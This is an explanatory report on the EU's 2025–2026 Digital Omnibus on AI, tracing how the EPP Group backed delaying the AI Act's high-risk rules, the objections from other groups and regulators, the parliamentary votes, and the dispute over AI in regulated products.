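# The EPP Group and the Digital Omnibus delay of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules

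## The AI Act's high-risk rules and the proposal to delay them (to November 2025)

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were set to start later, in stages. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed to postpone the duties on "high-risk" AI systems and loosen several other parts of the law. The proposal is known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, or AI omnibus. "Omnibus" is EU shorthand for a law that amends many existing rules at once. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP) Group, the largest in the European Parliament, backed the proposal, supplied one of Parliament's two lead negotiators and pressed for further cuts to the rules for AI built into regulated products. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states,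 adopted an amended version in June 2026. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026.

### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act sorts AI by the risk it poses. It bans a few practices, and those bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, have had their own duties since 2 August 2025. For some systems, the Act requires only transparency, such as marking AI-generated images, and it leaves most other AI unregulated.

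Of the AI systems the Act permits, high-risk ones face the strictest rules. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), as reproduced by AGORA, requires a provider (the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market) to manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, make human oversight possible and reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. The system must pass a conformity assessment before sale, and the provider must keep monitoring it afterwards. Deployers (the employers, banks or public authorities that use the system) have fewer duties.

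A system can become high-risk by either of two routes. One is Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education and policing. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* gives everyday examples, such as software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. These stand-alone systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. A provider can avoid the high-risk label by concluding that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task.

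According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 6*, AI falls under Annex I when it is a product covered by the EU laws listed there, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product. Section A of the annex includes the laws on lifts and medical devices, and the AI Act's duties apply directly to these products alongside the product law. Section B includes the laws on civil aviation and motor vehicles. Almost none of the Act applies directly to Section B products; the Commission has to work the high-risk requirements into each sector's own rules instead.

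Engineers cannot test a system against an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so much of the later argument was about standards. Harmonised standards are technical documents that turn the legal duties into concrete steps. The European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. A firm that follows one is legally presumed to comply. Standards are voluntary, but a firm that doesn't use them has to make its own case that it has done enough. Where product law lets manufacturers skip an outside assessment, they may do so for high-risk AI only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications that the Commission writes as substitutes, covering all the requirements.

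The standards were late, which Adam Leon Smith, a standards specialist, attributed to the complexity of the work, the need for consensus in an unusually large committee, and requirements in the Act that no existing international standard covered. The head of the testing industry's association told Armangau that many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their national authorities, without which nobody could approve the outside assessors.

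Article 113, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives as adopted in 2024, set 2 August 2026 as the general date of application, including for Annex III systems. The clause on products, and the obligations that depend on it, were to apply from 2 August 2027. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), which prints the old and proposed texts side by side, confirms both dates. Armangau gives only the 2026 date, as does Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. Counting from that date makes the Commission's proposed delay for products appear to be up to two years, when it was at most one.

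### The EPP Group and its two majorities

Members of the European Parliament sit in political groups of like-minded parties from different countries, and no group comes near a majority alone. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* compiles the official roll call from the June 2026 vote on the final law, including absentees. Its figures imply 718 sitting members, so a majority is 360 votes if all of them vote.

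| Group | Position | Seats |
|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (EPP) | centre-right | 184 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | centre-left | 136 |
| Patriots for Europe (PfE) | right of the EPP | 85 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | right of the EPP | 81 |
| Renew Europe | liberal | 77 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | green and regionalist | 53 |
| The Left | left | 45 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (ESN) | right of the EPP | 27 |
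| Non-attached members | none | 30 |

The EPP and its usual partners, S&D and Renew, together hold 397 seats. The EPP and the three groups to its right hold 377. The right-wing majority is fragile because it needs all three groups (without ESN the total is 350), and a handful of absences or defections can defeat it. But no other group has a comparable choice. S&D, Renew, the Greens and The Left together hold 311 seats, so they cannot pass anything without votes from the EPP or the groups to its right. The EPP can therefore negotiate with the centre-left while holding a credible alternative on the right.

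On 13 November 2025, six days before the Commission published the AI omnibus, the EPP won a vote on an earlier omnibus with the support of ECR, PfE and ESN. That omnibus concerned laws that require companies to report on, and take responsibility for, labour practices and environmental harm in their supply chains. After a compromise with the centre failed, the EPP's version passed by 382 votes to 249, Brussels Signal's *'EPP joins new right-wing majority' in European Parliament, say Patriots* reported. The Patriots celebrated a new majority, while the S&D member Eero Heinäluoma accused the EPP of becoming a "far-right playmate". Pascal Canfin of Renew criticised the EPP for switching partners from one day to the next, but he also blamed the left for rejecting the compromise.

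Days later, Agence Europe's *‘omnibus’ simplification package marks start of long battle over EU’s digital framework* raised the possibility that the same would happen to the digital rules.

### The calls for a pause in 2025

"Stop the clock" is the Brussels phrase for postponing when adopted rules start to apply, without repealing them. The idea of doing this for the AI Act reached ministers on 6 June 2025. Poland held the Council's rotating presidency, and its state secretary for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted the mechanism for parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that if standards and guidelines were not ready in time, "we should not rule out postponing some parts of the ...".

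The ministers agreed on little else. Andrews reports in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that the Czech deputy minister wanted two more years for everything not yet in force, while Spain's Óscar López preferred "synchronizing our clocks" to a pause. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late. Later that month the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, became the first head of government to call for a pause. His office confirmed that he would raise it at the EU summit, according to Privacy Daily's *Sweden Confirms Push for AI Act Pause; EC Hints at Simplifying Measure* (2025). He told the Swedish parliament that it was "confusing" for the Act to take effect without common standards.

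In early July the heads of over 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, called for a "two-year clock-stop" to allow time to simplify the law. Their request covered the rules for general-purpose models as well as those for high-risk systems (Pinsent Masons, *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025). More than 50 organisations, including the consumer body BEUC and the digital rights group Access Now, wrote to Virkkunen the same month to oppose any delay. They complained that there was no "credible evidence" that deregulation was necessary or would work (Kroet, *Privacy, consumer groups warn against delays and backtracking on AI Act*, 2025).

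Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 4 July that "There is no stop the clock," and also ruled out a grace period and a pause (European Commission, *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025*, 2025). A journalist then pointed out that Virkkunen had just told Politico that a decision on stopping the clock would come the next month. Regnier did not contradict this. He said the standards would be ready when they were ready.

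In mid-September, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi said the Commission should consider a pause. His 2024 report on competitiveness had shaped the Commission's agenda. The Commission refused again on 22 September. *EU Commission rebuffs calls to press pause on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the director Yvo Volman told a parliamentary committee an "overall moratorium" was not on the table.

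Neither refusal ruled out every kind of delay. Regnier said the Commission had to enforce the deadlines because they were in a law that Parliament and the Council had adopted. A new law could change them, and he mentioned in the same answer that a simplification omnibus was coming. Volman excluded an *overall* moratorium. Two months later, the Commission proposed a partial delay through a new law. It could therefore argue that it had kept its word, although anyone who had planned around "no pause" had reason to feel misled.

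By then Denmark had taken over the Council presidency. Member states were asked in a discussion note of 23 September, described in Agence Europe's *EU27 remain divided over potential postponement of implementation of AI Act*, whether the late standards justified a pause. The Danish digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, thought they did. "It's our fault if we're not ready," she said on 10 October. Stieffatre, in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, lists Czechia, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as supporters too. Stieffatre also relays a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe that talk of a pause gave governments a reason to put off appointing their authorities, when the lack of authorities was already one of the arguments for a pause. In November France and Germany jointly backed a one-year postponement of some obligations.

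Several of these people belong to the EPP family: Virkkunen comes from Finland's National Coalition Party, Kristersson led Sweden's Moderates, and Wildberger is a German Christian Democrat. Ursula von der Leyen, whose Commission was refusing a delay, also belongs to it. But the push for delay did not come from the EPP alone, since Standerski is from Poland's New Left, Olsen's party sits with Renew, and Draghi has no party.

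In Parliament, the EPP's clearest early advocate of a delay was Arba Kokalari, a Swedish Moderate who later became one of the two lead negotiators. Biometric Update's *Should the EU put a pause on rolling out the AI Act?* quotes her in June as saying "we should stop the clock for certain parts" if standards were not ready in time. The group as a whole was more cautious. Its position paper on digital policy of 7 October (EPP Group, 2025) called for the rapid adoption of a "comprehensive digital omnibus package" and for relief for firms slightly too large to count as small. On the AI Act's timetable, it asked for clear and timely information about when standards and guidelines would arrive and for an AI Office ready to enforce the rules, but not for a postponement. Kai Zenner, who ran the office of the German EPP member Axel Voss, was warier still. He told Andrews that Voss had warned during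 the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short, but that the worst outcome now would be for the EU to appear to give up its plans at the first opposition.

### The proposal of 19 November 2025

The Commission published the AI omnibus alongside the data omnibus, a proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity rules that Parliament considered separately. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) presents the changes to the AI Act as technical adjustments. It estimates savings of roughly €297 million to €433 million and includes no impact assessment.

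The proposal's main change was a conditional delay. The high-risk rules would start after the Commission adopted a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These measures could be harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. Annex III rules would apply six months after the decision and Annex I rules twelve months after it. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* points out that a finished standard would not start these periods without the decision. If the decision came too late or never came, the rules would apply anyway from 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I.

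If the Commission had confirmed on 1 March 2027 that the standards were ready, the Annex III rules would have applied from 1 September 2027 and the Annex I rules from 1 March 2028, three and five months ahead of the latest dates. If it had waited until 1 September 2027, the Annex III rules would still have begun on 2 December 2027, the latest date allowed, rather than six months after the decision. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the date for Annex III systems, and one after 2 August 2027 would not have changed it for Annex I products. The longest possible delay from the original dates was sixteen months for Annex III and twelve for Annex I. Firms would have found it hard to plan, because a decision at any point could have left them as little as six months before their deadline. Parliament and the Council later replaced the mechanism with fixed dates.

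Each month of delay would also exempt more high-risk systems from the rules. The Act exempts those already on the market when the rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission proposed tying this cut-off to the new start date, and specified that one unit sold before that date would exempt every later unit of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities would still have to comply by 2 August 2030.

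Outside the high-risk rules, the Commission proposed extra time for only one duty. From 2 August 2026, providers of generative AI must mark their output so that machines can detect it as artificial, but systems already on the market by then would have until 2 February 2027. The Commission did not propose postponing the bans already in force or the duties on general-purpose models.

Other provisions would permanently reduce obligations. The Act required providers and deployers to make sure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI; under the proposal, the Commission and member states would instead encourage them to do so. A provider that judged its own Annex III system not to be high-risk would no longer have to register it in the EU's public database, but would still have to document that judgement and show it to authorities on request. Small mid-caps, which are companies slightly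 too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises, would get simpler paperwork and lower maximum fines.

The Act already let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias. The Commission proposed extending this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Among other conditions, they would first have to show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough.

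Some parts of the proposal did not lighten the rules. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit, would become the sole enforcer for AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company developed both, and for AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. The Commission estimated that this would require 53 staff. It also planned an EU-level "sandbox", a supervised setting for trying out new systems, from 2028, and more opportunities to test AI embedded in products under real conditions. The proposal kept the division of Annex I into Sections A and B.

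The delay had to be adopted quickly. The original dates still applied until Parliament and the Council changed the law, and the Annex III rules were due to start in eight and a half months.

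## The EPP's case for delay and the objections to it (November 2025 to March 2026)

The EPP Group welcomed the package on the day the Commission published it, but its first statement did not mention the delay. That statement, *Simplify EU digital rules to boost innovation* (2025), concentrates on competitiveness and duplicated rules, and mentions the AI Act only in a list of laws the group was ready to update. Eva Maydell, one of the group's industry spokespeople, complained that money firms spent on box-ticking could not go to innovation. Lena Düpont, its home affairs spokeswoman, wanted a clearer definition of personal data and clearer rules on using data to train AI.

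### The EPP's arguments

Arba Kokalari, by then a lead negotiator for Parliament, and Axel Voss, who represented the EPP in the Civil Liberties Committee, made a fuller case for postponement on 18 March 2026. In the EPP Group's *Make it easier for EU companies to develop and use AI* (2026), Kokalari said that companies needed more time. *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, a European Parliament press release of the same day, explains that key standards might not be ready by 2 August 2026. Kokalari also argued that rules which were "too strict or not clear enough" could discourage companies from adding useful AI features, even safe ones. She said Europe had to make it easier for firms to innovate and invest if it wanted to become an "AI continent". Voss promised "fewer overlapping rules and lower costs for companies".

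Unclear rules are a weak argument for delay. A firm that can't tell whether its recruitment software does a narrow enough task to escape the high-risk label will be just as unsure under a later deadline, unless the Commission uses the extra time to publish usable guidance. Postponing the high-risk rules also does not change which systems they cover, although the EPP Group said that adopting the law before August would keep strict rules from "applying to low-risk applications". Kokalari's complaint was a case for clearer or narrower definitions, and the EPP later sought lighter rules for AI in products.

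Not everyone around the group wanted to reopen the Act. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, argued against it in a personal capacity before the proposal came out. He wrote *Don't abandon our values* with Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee responsible for the late AI standards. They accepted that the Act was hard to implement and that giving firms "a few more months" to prepare for the high-risk rules might be imperative. But they opposed a long suspension, which they thought would confirm that the EU was good at drafting laws and bad at enforcing them. Washington had reportedly asked Brussels to stop enforcing the Act, so a retreat would also look like submission. The Commission went on to propose a delay of up to sixteen months for stand-alone systems, well beyond the few months they had been willing to consider.

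Voss was also cautious when the Civil Liberties Committee first debated the digital package. According to Ermert's *Digital "Omnibus"*, he thought it unclear whether the drafts would bring legal certainty, and he urged colleagues not to rush because of the AI Act's timetable.

### What the Commission expected to save

Niestadt reports that the Commission estimated the AI omnibus would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, while the proposal itself gives a maximum of €433 million. The figures for literacy, the delay and small mid-caps in the table below also come from Niestadt. The figure for registration comes from the Commission's supporting documents, which *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) cites. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's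 own institutions.

| Proposed change | Estimated saving per year |
|---|---|
| Ending firms' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | €222.75 million |
| Postponing the high-risk rules | €68 million to €204 million |
| Extending relief for small firms to small mid-caps | €2.5 million |
| Ending registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk | up to €148,500 |

The delay accounts for just under half of the total at the high estimate and less than a quarter at the low one. It also saves money only while it lasts, whereas the change to the literacy duty was permanent. The largest saving was therefore unrelated to late standards. None of the four items covers the "overlapping rules" that Voss wanted to cut, because the Commission had not changed the division between the AI Act and product law.

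These figures measure administrative costs and exclude the investments that firms held back and the features they never launched, so they don't show whether Kokalari was right that the rules deterred companies. Researchers disagree about this. Niestadt cites one group that found some of the Act's transparency requirements may affect innovation, and another that calls its rules "guardrails, not barriers".

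An impact assessment could have examined the question, but the Commission did not carry one out, arguing that the amendments were "technical in nature". Its own guidelines require an assessment when a proposal is likely to have major effects or when the Commission has a choice between policy options. It had a choice, because even the business groups that wanted a delay disagreed about how to design it. In September 2025, Parliament had also asked for impact assessments of all legislative proposals.

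The Commission relied instead on a staff working document and brief consultations, including a four-week call for evidence in which business representatives asked for a new timetable. According to Niestadt, small and medium-sized firms mostly wanted support tools, guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law. S&D, the Greens and the consumer group BEUC all criticised the lack of an assessment. They had a good point, because ending a legal duty on every company that provides or deploys AI is hardly a "technical" change.

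### Late standards

The trade association DIGITALEUROPE made the readiness argument most bluntly, writing in *AI omnibus* (2026) that without standards, guidance and enforcement authorities, "compliance is not realistically possible". Legally, this goes too far, because standards are voluntary.

But complying without the standards is harder. A firm has to decide for itself what an "appropriate" level of accuracy is, and an authority may later disagree. The firm may also have to redo its work once the standard comes out. A company with a large legal department can absorb these risks more easily than a start-up. Some product makers would also have needed an outside assessment when many countries had no authority to approve the assessors. The EPP had good grounds for saying that firms needed more time, but not for saying that they couldn't prepare at all.

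Laura Caroli, in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, considered the member states' own delays "an even more substantial factor" in the trouble than standards. On that view, the governments asking for more time were responsible for part of the remedy.

Business groups also disagreed about how to set the start date given the lack of standards. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the rules to start only once standards and official guidance were available. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted a full year after the standards were in place. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, preferred the fixed dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Fixed dates make planning easier than dates tied to standards, but firms might have to comply before the standards are ready.

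By March, Kokalari was asking for "predictable" rules and Parliament's committees had chosen the same fixed dates as CCIA Europe. Fixed dates made planning easier but somewhat weakened the EPP's original argument. If firms couldn't comply without standards, a fixed date wouldn't solve the problem unless the standards arrived in time.

### Objections to the delay

S&D rejected a delay before the Commission had formally proposed one. On 11 November, six of its members responded to a leaked draft by writing to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. They included Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the original AI Act through Parliament. The S&D Group's *Safeguarding Europe's Regulatory Leadership in the Upcoming Digital Omnibus* (2025) "firmly opposes any delay", on the grounds that it would create legal uncertainty and expose people to the harms the Act was meant to prevent. S&D wanted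 the standards and guidance finished quickly instead.

The Commission answered that the Act would benefit safety and fundamental rights only if companies had clear guidance and support. It wrote in *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025) that companies should have to apply the high-risk rules "once the necessary support tools and standards are in place". S&D did not explain what firms should do if the standards weren't ready by August, and the Commission offered people affected by hiring or credit software nothing to make up for the longer wait.

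Greens/EFA's *Safeguard strong rules for European tech sovereignty* (2025), a letter of 12 November, argues that a delay would remove the pressure to finish the standards and reward those who had slowed the work down. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) goes further and holds the companies calling for a pause mainly responsible for the late standards. Its evidence is an open letter from July 2025 that BEUC itself had signed, which is weak support for so serious a charge. The complexity of the work and the need for consensus are at least as plausible an explanation.

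The worry about incentives doesn't depend on that accusation. Under the Commission's proposal, the rules could start later if the standards were finished later, up to the latest permitted date. Fixed dates would remove that incentive, although companies could still hope for a second postponement. BEUC agreed with CCIA Europe that any extension should be unconditional, and asked for it to be limited in time and non-renewable. BEUC also wanted the labelling of AI systems and content, and people's right to an explanation of decisions made with AI, to start on the original date.

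The data protection authorities, the EDPB and EDPS, accepted that some of the reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective", but worried about its effect on fundamental rights and doubted that a movable deadline would give firms legal certainty. They asked Parliament and the Council to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency, and to make any delay as short as possible. They also pointed out that a later start would let more systems qualify for the exemption for products already on the market. Kokalari and Voss did not address that point in their March statement, although the exempted systems could affect people long after the delay had ended.

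### Objections to the other changes

Critics agreed most widely that providers should keep registering the systems they judged not to be high-risk. Ermert reports that in the committee debate, Birgit Sippel of S&D criticised letting AI companies classify themselves. Companies could already do that under the 2024 law, but the omnibus would have made it harder for others to notice when they did.

In February 2026, about fifty organisations, including Amnesty Tech, BEUC and the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, wrote a joint letter solely about this. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* gives the text. The signatories wrote that without registration, authorities could not see if one country had, say, 3,000 exemptions and another only six. Honest providers could also lose business to rivals that had exempted themselves without good reason.

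The Commission replied that authorities could still ask to see a provider's reasoning, but an authority has to know that a system exists before it can ask. The Commission estimated that registering would take at most two and a half hours, or €100 per company, and expected at most 1,485 companies to benefit. The EDPB and EDPS called the savings "negligible", and it is hard to disagree. Even the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body that broadly supported the delay, wanted providers to register or notify these decisions where necessary.

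The proposal to replace companies' duty to "ensure" AI literacy with official encouragement at least offered a substantial saving. But S&D, the Greens, BEUC and the data protection authorities all wanted companies to remain obliged to train their staff. BEUC argued that the change would weaken enforcement and consumers' claims for compensation. The EDPB and EDPS did not object to official encouragement in addition to the duty, and suggested that guidance could help companies meet it.

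The dispute over sensitive data was more evenly balanced. A company may need data on ethnicity to find out whether its software treats ethnic groups differently, so the Commission wanted to let more firms use such data. In the committee debate on the whole digital package, Marina Kaljurand of S&D asked whether processing personal data in AI models was "automatically safer" than processing it elsewhere. BEUC feared that companies would judge for themselves when they needed the data and then find other uses for it. The EDPB and EDPS supported the change in principle, because undetected bias can do more harm than the processing. They wanted to limit it to cases where the bias was sufficiently serious and the data "strictly necessary", the test that already applied to high-risk systems.

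BEUC also opposed easier terms for small mid-caps, which can have up to 750 employees and a turnover of €150 million. A recruitment system from a company of that size can affect many people, and the EDPB and EDPS agreed that headcount is a poor guide to the harm a system may cause. The EPP had asked for this relief in October. Supporters of the relief argued that firms should not lose all their help as soon as they outgrow the definition of a small business.

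### The influence of large technology companies

Some opponents objected to reopening the Act at all. Shortly before the proposal, a joint letter from civil society groups and trade unions called for an immediate halt to any attempt to reopen it. In Greens/EFA's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), Kim van Sparrentak accused the Commission of giving in to "the Trump administration and Big Tech lobbies". She said that real simplification meant guidance, helpdesks and consistent enforcement, and proposed a single agency to supervise the largest companies, similar to one Zenner and Hallensleben had suggested. According to Stieffatre's *European Parliament up in arms over Commission's plan*, Leïla Chaibi of The Left planned a written question about the influence of US technology lobbies, with around thirty co-signatories from her group, the Greens and S&D. Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group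 LobbyControl called the package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

Michael McNamara of the centrist Renew group, later Parliament's other lead negotiator, shared the suspicion. Ermert reports that he found it astonishing that the Commission's drafts "reproduce proposals from the major Big Tech companies article by article".

The Commission maintained that it was upholding Europe's highest standards on fundamental rights and safety. European companies had also campaigned for a delay, and the European AI Forum's *Digital Omnibus strengthens European AI companies* (2025) welcomed the longer deadlines as a relief for them. CCIA Europe did not get everything it wanted, and Armangau reports that it complained about the Commission's failure to raise the computing threshold above which the Act treats a general-purpose model as a "systemic risk". Large technology companies clearly lobbied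 for a delay and stood to gain from it, but so did many others.

### Combining the delay with other changes

The Commission could have proposed the delay separately. Caroli argued that a short amendment to the Act's start dates might have passed in as little as a couple of months, leaving Parliament and the Council free to debate the rest. Because the Commission put everything into one law, a dispute about registration or sensitive data could hold up the postponement, and the original high-risk rules might then apply for a few months before a new law suspended them. Members who disliked the other changes therefore had a reason not to block the law altogether.

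In November 2025, S&D, the Greens and The Left were all planning to reject the Commission's proposals, according to Agence Europe. Table.Media's *AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that by 5 March 2026 the shadow rapporteurs, who follow a file for the groups that do not lead it, were also seeking to delay the rules.

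## Parliament's negotiating position and the dispute over AI in regulated products (January to May 2026)

Two parliamentary committees shared responsibility for the AI omnibus, so each chose a rapporteur, the member who leads work on a proposal and negotiates for Parliament. The Internal Market Committee picked Arba Kokalari of the EPP, and the Civil Liberties Committee picked Michael McNamara of Renew. On 19 January, two days before the formal appointments, Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported that Kokalari had promised to tackle "unnecessary bureaucracy and contradictory rules".

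The two rapporteurs' draft contained only what both could accept, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs present first amendments to text on revision of AI Act*, and the other groups' negotiators then proposed additions. The rapporteurs' summary of their own changes, in the committee report published in March (European Parliament, 2026), covers the postponement and adjustments on AI literacy, sensitive data, outside assessors, cybersecurity and sandboxes. It leaves out the transfer of product laws from Section A to Section B, which became the most disputed part of the position. The rapporteurs also declare that they used input from Google, Microsoft and Mistral, and from opponents of the delay such as Access Now.

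### The March compromise

On 18 March the two committees adopted a joint position by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions. The supporters included 33 EPP members, 21 from S&D, 14 from Renew and 8 Greens. Six of the nine votes against came from The Left and one from the EPP's Inese Vaidere. Birgit Sippel of S&D, who had criticised letting companies classify their own systems, abstained.

The EPP secured a postponement of the high-risk rules to fixed dates. The rules would apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products from 2 August 2028, whether or not the standards were ready. The Council had settled on the same dates on 13 March (Niestadt, 2026, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*). The EPP also secured lighter rules for AI in regulated products.

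In return, the centre-left and the Greens saved several duties that the Commission had wanted to drop or loosen. Providers that judged their own systems not to be high-risk would still have to register them, though on a shorter form. Companies would keep a legal duty on AI literacy, but only to "support" their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it was sufficient. The Council preferred the Commission's version of the literacy duty, according to Inside Privacy (2026). More firms could use sensitive data to look for bias, but only where "strictly necessary", the test the data protection authorities had asked for. Parliament also cut the extra time for marking AI-generated content from six months to three, ending on 2 November 2026.

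Both Parliament and the Council added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, on "nudifier" systems, which use AI to make sexually explicit or intimate images of real people without their consent. The EPP voted for a narrow version that exempted providers and deployers with effective safety measures, so a company with effective filters would be exempt even if a user occasionally got past them. It also left companies free to develop the general ability to create and edit images. Parliament's Culture Committee had suggested covering any system that "can generate or manipulate" sexualised images, audio or video of individuals. Many ordinary image generators could fall under that wording if users found a way around their filters.

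The full Parliament endorsed the position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) gives the following breakdown. Five members later told Parliament they had meant to vote differently, but this did not change the result.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPP | 167 | 0 | 0 |
| S&D | 101 | 2 | 3 |
| Patriots for Europe | 83 | 0 | 0 |
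| ECR | 74 | 0 | 0 |
| Renew | 57 | 0 | 12 |
| Greens/EFA | 38 | 7 | 3 |
| ESN | 25 | 0 | 2 |
| The Left | 9 | 25 | 3 |
| Non-attached | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| **Total** | **569** | **45** | **23** |

The Left was the only group in which most members voted against the package. S&D had rejected any delay in November, but only two of its members voted against one in March. Because the vote was on the whole package, it doesn't show how many S&D members had come to want a delay and how many accepted it in exchange for the nudifier ban and the duties they had saved.

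The EPP and the three groups to its right cast 349 of the 637 votes that day, enough to pass a text without the centre, but the EPP kept to the compromise. In a separate vote on the paragraph restoring registration, nearly all of the EPP joined S&D, Renew and the Greens in approving it by 471 votes to 161, while most of ECR and the Patriots opposed it. Piotr Müller, who followed the file for ECR, had already called the committee text "a step forward, but only a partial one" in the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*.

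### What moving the product laws would have changed

A factory press might have an AI camera system that stops the press when a worker's hand comes too close. If the EU's Machinery Regulation required an outside body to check the system, the 2024 AI Act classed it as high-risk, because machinery belonged to Section A of Annex I. The Act's requirements then applied to the system directly. A single combined assessment covered both laws, but the manufacturer had to meet the requirements of each.

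Parliament wanted to delete Section A, move its laws to Section B and write a link to the AI Act into each of twelve product laws, covering goods from toys and lifts to radio equipment and medical devices. The camera system would still have been high-risk. Its provider would still have had to manage risks and check training data, because the Machinery Regulation would have treated those AI Act requirements as its own "essential health and safety requirements". But the manufacturer would have shown compliance through the machinery procedure alone. The Commission could later have written more detailed rules for AI in machines, but it would have had to take the AI Act's requirements into account and could not have gone beyond them.

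The link covered the Act's technical requirements but not its separate section on the obligations of providers and deployers, so some duties would no longer have applied. For instance, the factory that ran the press would not have had a deployer's duties under the AI Act, although workplace safety laws would still have covered it.

Parliament also narrowed what counts as a safety function, which is part of the test for whether AI in a product is high-risk. AI that only makes a machine more convenient or efficient would not count, as long as its failure created no direct risk to health or safety. This change addressed Kokalari's complaint about strict rules for harmless features more directly than the delay or the transfer to Section B did.

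### The case against double regulation

Industry groups argued that manufacturers would have to do the same work twice. The *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus*, published by ERT, an association of large European companies, warns that overlapping and possibly conflicting paperwork and assessments could slow certification. It names makers of machinery, medical technology and radio equipment among those affected. DIGITALEUROPE pointed out that the Commission itself had proposed moving medical devices to Section B, and wanted it to treat comparable products the same way.

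German chancellor Friedrich Merz, whose Christian Democrats belong to the EPP, also backed lighter rules for industrial AI because product laws already covered much of it. A Siemens spokesperson said the reform had to deliver on the promise of "stopping double regulation" (Bracy, *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*).

S&D's Brando Benifei answered that moving every sector would split the Act into "twelve separate compliance logics". These would have been similar at first, because Parliament's amendments put almost identical paragraphs into each law. They could have diverged later as the Commission wrote detailed rules for each sector. A company selling the same AI component for lifts, toys and medical devices might then have had to follow three different sets of rules.

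McNamara accepted that overlapping duties should be reduced, but he warned that reducing them through sectoral laws could prove "deregulatory rather than simplifying". Casovan reports in *Notes from the AI Governance Center* that more than 40 civil society organisations raised the same concern. The concern had some basis in the text, which stopped the Commission from exceeding the AI Act's requirements but asked it only to "take into account" those requirements in its detailed rules. McNamara had nevertheless voted for the transfer in March.

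Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the work on the AI standards, hoped the high-risk rules would not be changed structurally. He wrote that such changes would "invalidate some of the foundations" of several years' work. This objection was awkward for the EPP because it had justified the delay by pointing to late standards, and its plan for products risked delaying some of them further.

### What compliance costs a company

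The ERT statement puts the initial compliance cost for a small or medium-sized firm developing a high-risk system at up to €319,000, followed by up to €150,000 a year. It also cites a higher initial cost of €600,000, which it says would cut such firms' profits by 30 to 40 per cent.

The €319,000 comes from the Commission's original impact assessment for the AI Act, which used a 2021 baseline. The €600,000 comes from a March 2025 study of AI standards by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. According to ERT, the later study adds costs the Commission did not fully count: compliance staff at about €100,000 a year, outside certification at more than €200,000, and 10 to 20 per cent of managers' time. Staff and certification alone come to over €300,000, slightly more than the gap between the two estimates. But salaries recur every year, so including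 them makes the "initial" cost look larger than a one-off bill would be. A firm that doesn't need outside certification would also pay much less.

The Commission has also given a far lower figure, an increase of 15 to 20 per cent, or about €23,850 to €40,400. That amount is on top of what a firm already spends, whereas the €319,000 is meant to be the whole initial cost of complying. Critics and supporters of the Act can therefore both cite the Commission for figures that differ by more than €250,000.

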